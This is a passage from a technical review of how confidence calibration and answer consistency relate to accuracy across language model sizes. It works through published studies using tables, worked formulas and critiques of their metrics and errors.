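Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) report a more favourable result for small models in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*. They tested five models, from the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3-3B to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and concluded that calibration stays about the same as models get smaller. Their measure, "Calibration-AUC", is the AUROC, which measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It doesn't show whether answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

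The confidence scores came from token probabilities rather than a number the model stated. The table shows results for P(True) applied to a single greedy answer. Another language model judged which answers were correct.

| Question set | Ministral-3-3B: accuracy | Ministral-3-3B: AUROC | GPT-4.1: accuracy | GPT-4.1: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 36.5% | 0.57 | 65.0% | 0.71 |
| MMLU | 34.9% | 0.67 | 55.8% | 0.62 |
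| MedMCQA (medical exam questions) | 20.2% | 0.65 | 42.2% | 0.64 |

GPT-4.1's confidence separated its correct answers from its wrong ones much better on TruthfulQA, and the small model's did so slightly better on the other two sets. Kapikiran and colleagues also tried eight other scoring methods. In the best one for Ministral on MMLU and MedMCQA, the model chose among up to four sampled answers and then judged its choice, and the score fell if it gave a high probability to "none of the above". This raised the AUROC to 0.72 on MMLU and 0.74 on MedMCQA. They base their claim that calibration is stable across sizes on the best of the nine methods for each model and question set. Because they chose each best method using the same questions they scored it on, every model looks somewhat better than it would on new questions.

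This evidence is compatible with Shen's. On TruthfulQA, the two 3-billion-parameter models Shen tested had AUROCs of 0.47 and 0.54, not far below Ministral's 0.57. The larger differences elsewhere may come from the other models and questions, or from whether confidence was measured by stated numbers or token probabilities. Stated numbers cluster near the top of the scale, so many right and wrong answers get the same score, while their token probabilities can still differ slightly.

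Confidence is also less useful in a small, less accurate model, even if it separates right answers from wrong ones as well as it does in a large model. Suppose a confidence threshold keeps 50% of a model's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. If the model answers 420 of 1,000 questions correctly, the threshold keeps 210 right answers and 174 wrong ones, so 55% of the kept answers are right. If it answers only 200 correctly, the threshold keeps 100 right answers and 240 wrong ones, so 29% are right.

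### Probabilities over lists of facts

Kissling and colleagues measured token-based confidence on 7,731 facts for 21 models that continue text, with 125 million to 12 billion parameters. For each fact, they put every candidate answer into a sentence, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", and calculated the sentence's probability under the model, rather than having the model write an answer. They rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1 and took the largest as the confidence. Their calibration error is like the ECE, except that each bin holds the same number of answers.

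| Model | Accuracy | Error with one wording | Error averaged over five wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 15.6% | 0.299 | 0.116 |
| OPT 6.7B | 42.8% | 0.154 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 21.6% | 0.247 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 51.0% | 0.114 | 0.034 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.6% | 0.170 | 0.036 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.7% | 0.129 | 0.039 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.2% | 0.086 | 0.048 |

With one wording, the models were overconfident, but the larger ones were less so. Adding the calibration error to the accuracy gives a rough estimate of average confidence, about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama and 71% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Unlike stated confidence, this estimated confidence rises with model size, but accuracy rises faster. Kissling and colleagues also attribute the larger models' better calibration mainly to their higher accuracy.

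The rescaling may cause some of the overconfidence. If a model gives one candidate a probability of 0.02 and the only other candidate 0.002, rescaling raises the first to 91%, even though the model gave both a low probability. In models below 1 billion parameters, longer lists of candidates reduced the calibration error, because confidence fell faster than accuracy.

Averaging over five wordings gave the lowest error for most models. If three of the five wordings produce the same answer, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average is 2.4/5, or 0.48, because the two wordings that disagree count as zero. This is sensible, but any method that lowers confidence will help an overconfident model. The method sometimes chooses a different answer, since it takes the one with the lowest confidence among the five. For OPT 125M, the averaged confidences had a Brier score of 0.130, while a constant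 confidence of 15.6%, the model's ordinary accuracy, would score 0.132. For Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding figures were 0.076 and 0.235, so averaging seems to provide information about which of that model's answers are right.

Larger models were not better calibrated on every dataset. On Wiki-FACTOR, where each question has four possible continuations, accuracy rose from 45.9% for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to 59.0% for the 9-billion-parameter one, but calibration error with one wording also rose, from 0.189 to 0.284. These models were probably underconfident. Subtracting the errors from the accuracies gives average confidences of about 27% and 31%, close to an even split among four options. If confidence barely changes, higher accuracy increases an underconfident model's calibration error and reduces an overconfident model's.

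### Frequency among sampled answers

Small base models are best calibrated when confidence is measured by how often they give the same answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on trivia questions, SimpleQA's questions about obscure facts, and two sets of mathematics problems. They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence.

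Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with 1 billion parameters or fewer, and more accurate models were not noticeably better calibrated than less accurate ones. A small base model may therefore be wrong on most questions and still give each answer about as often as that answer is correct, because it rarely repeats an answer it has little basis for. In earlier studies of multiple-choice questions, by contrast, the token probabilities of larger base models were often better calibrated.

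Nakkiran and colleagues explain this through the way pretraining works. Suppose a model gives one answer 70% of the time on a group of questions but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Pretraining penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct text. If we consider only whether the answer is right, the average penalty is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

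Lowering the probability of that answer from 0.7 to 0.6 reduces the penalty to 0.673. Training should produce this improvement if it is easy to learn. To make the change, the model has to lower the probability of every phrasing of the answer, starting with the first token, so it must predict its likely answer before it starts writing.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that perfect calibration of this kind is equivalent to having no such improvement left to make. They assume that pretraining finds the improvements and that models can predict their own answers well enough, and the experiments support both assumptions. Base models were poorly calibrated when they reasoned through a mathematics problem first, and so could not easily predict their final answer. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 also had trouble predicting its answers, and was poorly calibrated, when it had to answer one set of mathematics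 problems in full sentences. Very small models may therefore be an exception for some answer formats.

The explanation also requires the questions to resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect good calibration on TruthfulQA, whose questions target misconceptions.

### What instruction tuning does

Instruction tuning often makes models overconfident, but the effect depends on the type of training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one fine-tuned on example answers, and one then trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (direct preference optimisation). The first two were fairly well calibrated, and the third was much worse. Unlike fine-tuning on example answers, preference training does not use the same penalty as pretraining.

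Training that rewards right answers can have a similar effect. Suppose a model's best answer is right 60% of the time and its only alternative is right the other 40%. If the model gives them in those proportions, it is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if it always gives the best answer. The reward is therefore highest when the model gives the best answer 100% of the time, even though that answer is right only 60% of the time. Benchmarks that reward guessing favour the same behaviour.

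Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effect of this later training from the effect of the chat format, the markers that divide a conversation into user and assistant turns. The table gives the ECE on MMLU, based on the token probabilities of the answer letters. This ECE covers the confidence in all four options, not just the chosen one, so the values are not comparable with the earlier ones.

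| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Most of the increase in calibration error came from the training, and the chat format added a little more. Accuracy rose in every case, so lower accuracy cannot explain the worse calibration. In each family, the error rose at least about twice as much in the smaller model. Three families are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that users of small chat models have more reason to distrust the models' probabilities.

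Base models were also poorly calibrated when asked to state a percentage. For the base version of Gemma 3 4B, the ECE was 0.456 with stated percentages, compared with 0.062 with the probabilities of the answer letters and 0.021 with P(True). After instruction tuning, the ECE for stated percentages in the chat format was 0.713. Gemma's stated confidence was then hardly more informative than giving 96% to every option, which would produce an ECE of 0.71 because three of the four options are always wrong.

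Instruction tuning harms calibration less clearly when models answer without options. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, compared base and instruction-tuned models of 1 to 13 billion parameters on about 420 general-knowledge questions, with and without options. With options, tuning worsened calibration on many of their measures. Without options, it improved calibration on some of them, even though the tuned models gave fewer right answers. Many of these measures convert entropy, the spread of the token probabilities, into a score between 0 and 1. This score doesn't estimate the chance of being right, so a close match with accuracy may partly be luck. Moore and colleagues also used only single runs, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues used repeated sampling when they found overconfidence in free-text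 answers.

### Why a calibrated model has to be inconsistent

If answer frequencies match accuracy, a model's samples have to disagree wherever it is unsure. The chance that two samples match is the sum of the squared answer probabilities, as it was for guesses. If *c* is the largest of these probabilities, then

$$\sum_i q_i^2 \;\le\; c\sum_i q_i = c$$

Agreement between samples therefore cannot exceed confidence. In a calibrated model, average confidence equals the accuracy of the most common answers, so average agreement cannot exceed that accuracy. If a calibrated model's most common answers are right on 20% of questions, two samples match at most 20% of the time on average. A model with the same accuracy whose samples match more often is overconfident.

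Calibration also limits how often a model can consistently give the same wrong answer. When a calibrated model gives the same answer to a question 90% of the time, that answer is wrong for only about one such question in ten. The hypothetical small model with false beliefs on 10% of questions exceeds this limit, because when at least nine out of ten of its answers matched, they were right only 67% of the time.

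Greedy decoding hides the disagreement among a model's sampled answers because it always gives the top answer. When a calibrated model has 50% confidence in its top answers to many questions, about half of those answers are wrong, even though greedy decoding gives the same answer each time a question is repeated.

The wording of a model's answer usually gives no sign of doubt. "The capital of Myanmar is Yangon" reads the same whether the model gave Yangon a probability of 0.5 or 0.99. A hedged reply, such as "I think it's Yangon, but I'm not sure", has its own probability, which depends on how often people hedge in similar passages. Quiz answers and encyclopaedia articles rarely contain hedges, so a base model trained on them will rarely hedge, however well its probabilities match its accuracy. To detect the doubt, a user has to see those probabilities or sample several answers to the same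 question.

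## Whether consistency predicts correctness across model sizes

Someone using a single model wants to know whether its consistent answers are right more often than its other answers. A developer choosing between models may instead want to know whether the more consistent model is also more accurate. Evidence for one claim doesn't support the other. For example, a model that gives consistent answers to only 40% of questions may get almost all of those right, while a model that always picks the first of four options is perfectly consistent but right about a quarter of the time. Consistency is a good sign of correctness within the first model, but a developer who used it to choose between the two would pick the less accurate one.

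### Small and medium-sized models compared

Pinhanez and colleagues provide data on both claims. Here, an answer is consistent if it passes their nine-of-ten rule. The table gives some of their results for MMLU-Redux, a revised version of MMLU with four options per question. The last column is calculated from the published shares.

| Model | Temperature | Questions answered consistently | Accuracy on those | Accuracy overall | Share of errors that were stable |
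|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 0.3 | 53% | 81% | 59.0% | 26% |
| | 1.0 | 11% | 94% | 42.8% | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.3 | 79% | 73% | 64.5% | 61% |
| | 1.0 | 50% | 86% | 61.6% | 19% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0.3 | 99% | 71% | 70.0% | 97% |
| | 1.0 | 98% | 71% | 67.9% | 94% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 98% | 81% | 80.5% | 95% |
| | 1.0 | 94% | 83% | 80.5% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.3 | 96% | 84% | 82.6% | 88% |
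| | 1.0 | 87% | 88% | 82.3% | 59% |

At a temperature of 0.3, the base version of Llama-3-8B answered 53 of every 100 questions consistently, 43 of them correctly and 10 incorrectly. Keeping only these answers raises accuracy from 59% to 81% but leaves almost half of the questions unanswered. For another 29 questions, the model's answers were inconsistent and the correct option was not the most common. Consistent errors therefore made up 10 of the 39 errors, or 26%.

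Llama-3.3-70B answered 98 of every 100 questions consistently. Its accuracy on those was 81%, compared with 80.5% overall, so the gain is one point at most. It answered 18 questions consistently but incorrectly and one inconsistently and incorrectly, so a consistency check would have missed about 95% of its errors.

An accurate model has less room to improve, which could explain part of the difference. AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how many answers are right. For a test that an answer simply passes or fails,

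$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_{\text{right}} - p_{\text{wrong}}}{2}$$

Here the two *p*s are the shares of right and wrong answers that pass the nine-of-ten rule. For the 8-billion-parameter base model, 70% of right answers and 26% of wrong ones passed, which gives an AUROC of 0.72. For the 70-billion-parameter model, 99% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones passed, which gives an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than chance. The rule was therefore much worse at separating the larger model's right answers from its wrong ones, even after allowing for that model's higher accuracy.

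### Instruction tuning and temperature

Some of that contrast comes from training rather than size. Meta released Llama 3.3 70B only as an instruction-tuned model, so Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a fairer comparison than the base model. The 8B instruct model's consistent answers were about 9 percentage points more accurate than its answers overall, and 61% of its errors were stable. The gap between the two sizes is still large, but much smaller than the gap between 26% and 95%.

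Instruction tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy by 5.5 points and its consistency by much more. Out of every 100 questions, consistent right answers rose from 43 to 58 and consistent wrong ones from 10 to 22. IBM's Granite 3.1 8B followed a similar pattern. Instruction tuning raised the share of questions it answered consistently from 63% to 78%, and the share of its errors that were consistent from 43% to 60%. In both versions, 71% of consistent answers were right.

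Raising the temperature recovers much of the lost information. At a temperature of 1.0, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was consistent on 50% of questions and right on 86% of those. The base model at 0.3 was consistent on a similar share, 53%, and right on 81% of those. The differences between the model's more and less certain answers therefore survived tuning, but tuning seems to have concentrated the probabilities so much that sampling at 0.3 no longer showed them. This fits the overconfidence that other researchers have found in tuned models.

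Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 also helped with one of the larger models, Qwen2.5-72B. The stable share of its errors fell from 88% to 59%, and the AUROC of the nine-of-ten rule rose to about 0.67, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. Mixtral hardly changed, and Llama-3.3-70B changed only a little. Inconsistency can therefore still help identify a large model's errors, but a temperature that works for one model may be almost useless for another.

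Too high a temperature also makes the test useless, because the model gives too few consistent answers. At a temperature of 1.0, the base version of Llama-3-8B was right on 94% of its consistent answers, but it answered only 11% of questions consistently.

Pinhanez and colleagues also fitted a line to the results at 0.3 for the small and medium-sized models, where *a* is overall accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy on consistent answers} \approx 0.374 + 0.563\,a$$

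The line gives 66% for a model that is right half the time and 82% for one that is right 80% of the time. The expected gain shrinks from 16 points to 2 and disappears at an accuracy of about 86%. The line explains only about half of the variance, so it shows a rough trend and can't reliably predict the result for any one model.

### Errors and limits in these results

The published table contains some mistakes. It gives the share of consistent wrong answers for Llama-3-8B at 0.3 as 104%. The other three shares add up to 90%, so the correct figure must be about 10%, which is what the calculations above use.

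Another mistake affects the size comparison. The table's rows for the instruction-tuned versions of Granite 3.2 8B and Granite 3.1 2B are identical to three decimal places at all three temperatures. The two models scored very differently on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, so one row is almost certainly a copy of the other. No other instruction-tuned model of that size was tested on MMLU-Redux.

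The base versions of Granite 3.1 still allow a comparison of sizes within one family. At 0.3, the 2-billion-parameter model was consistent on 24% of questions and right on 76% of those, although its overall accuracy was 46.5%. The 8-billion-parameter model was consistent on 63% and right on 71% of those, and its overall accuracy was 57.5%. Stable errors made up 14% of the smaller model's errors and 43% of the larger one's. This is only one pair, but both are base models of the same generation, so the difference is more likely to come from size.

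On MedQA, consistency sometimes didn't predict correctness. The instruction-tuned 2- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Granite 3.1 were both consistent on 75% of questions at 0.3, so their consistency didn't show which model was more accurate. The smaller model was right on 29% of its consistent answers and 29.6% of all its answers, and the larger one on 42% and 43.3%. Consistency was more informative for Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a model fine-tuned on medical text. At 0.7, that model was consistent on 60% of questions and right on 79% of those, compared with 70.1% overall.

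Several other MedQA figures are hard to believe. The first-generation Llama 7B gave consistent answers to 16–20% of questions at every temperature, but almost none of those answers were right, even though guessing among five options should get about a fifth right. The scoring program may have counted unreadable replies as wrong answers that matched each other. Some figures in the MedQA table also contradict each other, so the MMLU-Redux results deserve more weight.

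The order of the options never changed, so position bias may have made some models look more consistent in both tests. Pinhanez and colleagues also warn that the larger models may have seen the benchmark questions in training. That would add to their consistent right answers, but would not explain why they repeated so many wrong ones.

### The formula applied to a larger model

The three-group formula from the earlier discussion of knowledge and guessing suggests why the gain shrinks. Suppose a larger imaginary model knows 75% of the answers, guesses on 5% of the questions and has false beliefs about the other 20%. As before, known and falsely believed answers are consistent 90% of the time, guesses are consistent 10% of the time, and one guess in five is right. Accuracy on its consistent answers is then

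$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 \times 0.2}{0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 + 0.20 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.676}{0.860} \approx 0.79$$

The table compares it with the original small model and with a version of the larger model that has no more false beliefs than the small one.

| | Small model | Larger model | Larger model with fewer false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, guessed, falsely believed | 30%, 60%, 10% | 75%, 5%, 20% | 85%, 5%, 10% |
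| Accuracy on all questions | 42% | 76% | 86% |
| Questions answered consistently | 42% | 86% | 86% |
| Accuracy on consistent answers | 67% | 79% | 89% |
| Share of errors that are stable | 24% | 77% | 67% |

Keeping only consistent answers raises accuracy by 25 points in the small model but by only 3 in either version of the larger one. The larger model gains less mainly because it guesses less, since its gain is small even when false beliefs make up the same 10% of questions in both sizes. Guesses cause 480 of the small model's 580 errors per 1,000 questions, and most of these vary, so the check removes them. In the larger model, guesses cause only 40 of 240 errors.

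These shares are invented. The small model is much less accurate than the base version of Llama-3-8B. But its gain from consistency is similar (25 points, compared with 22), and so is the share of its errors that are stable (24%, compared with 26%). The real data don't show how many of Llama-3.3-70B's stable errors were false beliefs. At a low temperature, a model can also repeat a guess nine times out of ten because it slightly prefers one option.

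### Are more consistent models more accurate?

Larger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, but among models of similar size the link can be weak. In the MMLU-Redux test at 0.3, deepseek-llm-7b was consistent on 74% of questions and had 48.5% accuracy. The base version of Llama-3-8B was consistent on only 53% but had 59% accuracy. Among the medium-sized models, Mixtral was the most consistent and the least accurate.

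Across the eight small models with distinct results, the correlation between consistency and accuracy is 0.65. It falls to 0.25 without the base version of Granite 3.1 2B, which was both very inconsistent and inaccurate, and rises to 0.81 when the three medium-sized models are added to all eight. Most of the correlation therefore comes from a few models at the extremes, and consistency is little help in predicting which of two 8-billion-parameter models is more accurate.

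Pinhanez and colleagues report correlations, at the same temperature, of 0.70 on MMLU-Redux and 0.91 on MedQA between a model's overall accuracy and its accuracy on its consistent answers. These correlations don't show that more consistent models are more accurate, since a very consistent but inaccurate model would also fit the pattern.

*How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (2024) proposes a score that doesn't reward consistency for its own sake. For facts that appeared in a model's training text, it subtracts the rate of consistent wrong answers from the rate of consistent right ones:

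$$\text{net score} = \text{consistently right} - \text{consistently wrong}$$

For facts that did not appear, it treats inconsistent or uninformative answers as desirable, since the model has no basis for a firm answer.

The same subtraction can be done with the MMLU-Redux shares at 0.3, though nobody knows which of those facts were in the training text. Mixtral scores 41 (70 − 29) and Qwen2.5-72B scores 66 (81 − 15), so Qwen ranks higher even though Mixtral is more consistent. deepseek-llm-7b scores only 8, compared with 33 for the base version of Llama-3-8B and 36 for the tuned one. The tuned Llama scores only 3 points higher than the base version because it gives 15 more consistent right answers per 100 questions but also 12 more consistent wrong ones.

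*ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) measured the consistency of 25 models but not their correctness. It asked each model for five facts on each of 15 topics, repeating each request for 100 invented users of different ages, occupations and backgrounds. It then used embeddings to measure how similar each model's replies to different users were. Scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.91, with Grok-4 at the top and several lightweight models near the bottom.

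This fits the pattern of larger models being more consistent, but it doesn't show that they are more accurate. A model that repeated the same five false claims to every user would score very well, and better than a model that chose different true facts for different users. Banyas and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the facts. They were studying whether models give different groups of people different information, and their score suits that question better.

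### Rewordings across six sizes of one family

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how 13 models respond to different wordings of the same question. Six were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, and two automatic checks removed any that changed the meaning. Human annotators agreed with these checks on 97% of the pairs they reviewed from SimpleQA and 98% of those from TruthfulQA.

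The models answered without random sampling, and other language models graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The table gives the TruthfulQA results for Qwen3 with its step-by-step reasoning mode turned off. The third column is the share of questions on which the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across the rewordings. The last column, calculated from the published rates, is the accuracy on questions whose grade never changed.

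| Size | Accuracy on original wording | Grade differed from the most common one | Accuracy where the grade never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 20.4% | 21.9% | 18% |
| 1.7B | 16.9% | 23.1% | 16% |
| 4B | 35.7% | 19.0% | 41% |
| 8B | 47.4% | 15.7% | 53% |
| 14B | 62.6% | 11.7% | 65% |
| 32B | 65.2% | 13.7% | 68% |

The larger models were generally both more accurate and more consistent. Within each model, accuracy differed only slightly between questions with a stable grade and the rest. Accuracy on the stable questions was about 6 points higher at 4 and 8 billion parameters, about 3 points higher at 14 and 32 billion, and slightly lower in the two smallest models. Some of the underlying rates differ slightly between the paper's tables, so a difference of a point or two means little.

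The test probably understates the value of consistent answers because it compares grades instead of the answers themselves. The imaginary Model C, which named Mandalay, Yangon, Bago and Taunggyi as the capital of Myanmar, would look perfectly consistent because every answer gets the grade "incorrect". Comparing the cities would have shown that its answers were inconsistent. This problem is probably worst for the smallest models, which make the most errors and may make the most varied ones. The results therefore don't show that consistency is useless at 0.6 billion parameters.

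Abstentions also distort comparisons between models. On SimpleQA, Qwen3 0.6B had the most consistent grades in its family, differing from the most common grade on 9.1% of questions, but it declined to answer 90% of the questions and got none right. Qwen3 32B declined 28% and got 4.2% right, and its grades were less consistent, differing on 15.0%. Llama-3.1-8B was more consistent than either because it declined 96%.

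A more consistent model can be much less accurate, even when it rarely abstains. GPT-4.1-mini declined only 4.4% of SimpleQA questions, and its grade differed from the most common one on 6.9%. It was right on 15.7% and wrong on almost all the rest. GPT-4.1's grade differed more often, on 13.9%, but it was right on 38.3%.

Larger models more often repeated their right answers when questions were reworded. In 61% of the cases where Qwen3 8B answered a SimpleQA question correctly, "correct" was not the most common grade across the rewordings. This fell to 33% for Qwen3 32B and 11% for GPT-4.1. The Qwen3 figures are imprecise because the 8B model gave only 31 right answers and the 32B model only 43. Still, they suggest that a single right answer from a small model to an obscure question is weak evidence that it can reliably recall the fact.

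Faghih and colleagues conclude that consistency rises with model size, based on averages over TruthfulQA, SimpleQA and two sets of mathematics problems. The TruthfulQA results mostly support this. On SimpleQA, the closest of the four to a test of obscure facts, the smallest model was an exception, and consistency differed little among the models of 8 to 32 billion parameters.

### Stability inside the model

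A model's internal state can also change when a question changes, even if the answer stays the same. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, measured this in 16 models from four families. Their benchmark, EpiStableBench, covers 2,592 facts and 1,819 mathematics problems. Each item includes the original question and versions that change its wording, format, context or language, for a total of 76,766 questions.

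For each question, they recorded the model's internal state just before the first word of its answer. They removed changes that affected all items alike, such as the general effect of switching to another language, and measured how far the state for each fact still moved. They then divided this distance by the typical distance between two different facts of the same kind. If the average result is *D*, the stability score is

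$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{1+D}$$

A fact scores 1 if its internal state doesn't move, and 0.5 if that state moves as far as the typical distance to the state of another fact of the same kind.

Within a model, this score helped predict which correct answers would stay correct. Shi and colleagues took items that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had answered correctly in their original form, calculated their stability with one type of question left out, and then tested the model on that type. It answered 83.8% of the most stable items correctly and 66.3% of the least stable ones.

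The score only slightly improved predictions based on the model's outputs. For Qwen2.5-7B, adding it raised the AUROC for predicting failures from 0.715 to 0.717. Using it together with a second measure, of whether facts of the same kind keep the same arrangement relative to one another, raised the AUROC to 0.733. The second measure applies to whole categories of questions, so it may partly reflect which categories are easier.

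Stability did not rise steadily with model size. Each cell in the table gives a model's size, accuracy on the factual questions and stability score.

| Family | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3B: 76.6%, 0.355 | 7B: 81.4%, 0.407 | 14B: 82.5%, 0.445 | 32B: 86.6%, 0.394 |
| OLMo-2 | 1B: 59.9%, 0.302 | 7B: 83.2%, 0.455 | 13B: 86.5%, 0.562 | 32B: 90.3%, 0.440 |
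| Gemma 3 | 1B: 65.3%, 0.486 | 4B: 80.1%, 0.559 | 12B: 80.7%, 0.519 | 27B: 80.8%, 0.586 |
| Llama 3 | 1B: 63.0%, 0.427 | 3B: 77.9%, 0.546 | 8B: 71.9%, 0.576 | 70B: 78.5%, 0.638 |

Across all 16 models, the correlation between factual accuracy and stability is only about 0.26. The largest model in every family was more stable than the smallest, so size seems to matter somewhat for stability. But in the Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 families, the largest model was less stable than the second largest, even though it was more accurate. In the Llama family, the 8-billion-parameter model was more stable than the 3-billion-parameter one but less accurate.

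The comparison between models is also less reliable than the comparison within a model. When Shi and colleagues left out the step that divides by the typical distance between facts, the new ranking of models had a correlation of only 0.23 with the original. For the ranking of individual items, the correlation was 0.65. Neither comparison directly measures whether the answers agree, and a model's internal state can be very stable even when its belief is false.

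### Question difficulty as a common cause

Mixing easy and hard questions can make consistency look more informative than it is. A model is likely to answer correctly and consistently about a famous fact, and wrongly and inconsistently about an obscure one. Consistency then correlates with accuracy across the whole set, even if it doesn't help predict which answers are right among equally difficult questions.

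*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested this explanation with agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. The paper ran four large models ten times each on 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. The models could search for and read those documents, so this was not a closed-book test. To measure consistency, the paper counted the different sequences of actions across the ten runs, treating one or two as consistent and four or more as inconsistent.

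Accuracy was 82–87% on tasks with consistent sequences and 41–65% on tasks with inconsistent ones. To control for difficulty, Mehta grouped the questions by the average accuracy of all four models. The table gives the accuracy gap between consistent and inconsistent tasks for all questions and for the 132 easy ones.

| Model | Gap on all questions | Gap on easy questions | Inconsistent easy questions |
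|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.6 points | 11.2 points | 58 |
| GPT-5 | 32.8 points | 6.8 points | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.1 points | −0.5 points | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.3 points | 16.5 points | 23 |

Difficulty accounts for much of the gap in every model, and apparently all of it in Claude. The figures for Claude and GPT-5 depend on fewer than ten inconsistent questions each. The method may also overcorrect for difficulty, since a quarter of each question's difficulty score comes from the tested model's own accuracy. Grouping questions partly by whether the model got them right tends to shrink the gap within each group. When Mehta used the exact difficulty scores instead of groups, the link between consistency and accuracy stayed clear for Gemini, was weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and disappeared for Claude.

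On hard questions, consistency was a poor sign of accuracy. The models answered consistently in 61 cases, and the scoring marked 52 of those answers wrong. About 30% of the 52 were right but written differently from the expected answer, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul". After correcting for this, more than half of the consistent answers were still wrong.

Claude, the most accurate model, again had a high share of stable errors, with 61% of its wrong majority answers coming from consistent tasks, compared with 25% for Llama. Both models are large, so size alone doesn't determine how often errors are stable.

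A signal that mainly reflects difficulty can still help users, because they usually don't know which questions are hard for the model. When Mehta kept only the answers on which three runs agreed, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 79.6% to 88.1%, and 55% of the questions still had an answer. Gemini's accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 73.4%.

Difficulty also complicates comparisons between model sizes, because a question that is hard for an 8-billion-parameter model may be easy for one with 70 billion. Llama-3.3-70B may have given so few inconsistent answers on MMLU-Redux partly because few of the questions were near the limit of its knowledge. Larger models are less consistent on harder questions. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 was right 76% of the time, and its grade differed from its most common grade on 9% of questions. On SimpleQA, it was right 38% of the time, and its grade differed on 14%. A fairer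 test of size would give each model questions on which it has the same overall accuracy, and compare how much more often its consistent answers are right than its inconsistent ones.

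## What happens when consistency is raised on purpose

Comparing existing models can't show whether consistency itself makes answers more accurate, because model size and question difficulty affect both consistency and accuracy. A stronger test is to make a model more consistent and see whether its accuracy also rises. Most such experiments also teach the model correct answers, so they need a control model that is taught the same answers but not trained to be more consistent.

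### Penalising disagreement between wordings

Elazar and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2021 on BERT-base, which has about 110 million parameters. They showed it several ParaRel patterns for the same fact and penalised it when the patterns produced different probabilities for the possible answers. If *Q* with the subscripts *n* and *m* stands for the probabilities under two patterns, the penalty is

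$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{n<m} \left[ D(Q_n \,\|\, Q_m) + D(Q_m \,\|\, Q_n) \right], \qquad D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose one wording gives Yangon 0.5, Naypyidaw 0.3 and Mandalay 0.2, and another gives them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The penalty is then about 0.20. It falls to zero when both wordings give the same probabilities, whether the most probable answer is Naypyidaw or Yangon.

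Because the penalty does not depend on whether answers are correct, Elazar and colleagues combined it with BERT's original training task of filling gaps in text, using sentences built from the same patterns. The training covered three relations: a work's original language, what a thing is named after, and the network that first broadcast a programme. They tested the model on 25 other relations, so it could not improve by memorising the tested facts.

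| Extra training | Consistency | Accuracy | Right under every pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 45.6% | 27.3% |
| Gap filling only | 60.9% | 46.9% | 30.9% |
| Gap filling and penalty | 64.0% | 47.4% | 33.2% |
| Penalty only | 80.8% | 16.9% | 9.1% |

The full method raised both consistency and accuracy, but gap filling alone produced 1.3 of the 1.8 points gained in accuracy. The penalty alone made the model far more consistent but far less accurate. It did worse than a rule that always gives the most common answer for each relation, which was right 24.4% of the time on the same test.

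### Training on reworded questions

Researchers have recently fine-tuned larger models on reworded questions instead. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write difficult rewordings. They rewarded it when a rewording led another model to a wrong answer and a judging model classified the meaning as unchanged. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on such rewordings of short factual questions from the SimpleQuestions dataset.

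To test the result, they reworded each question eight times and dropped any version that changed the meaning.

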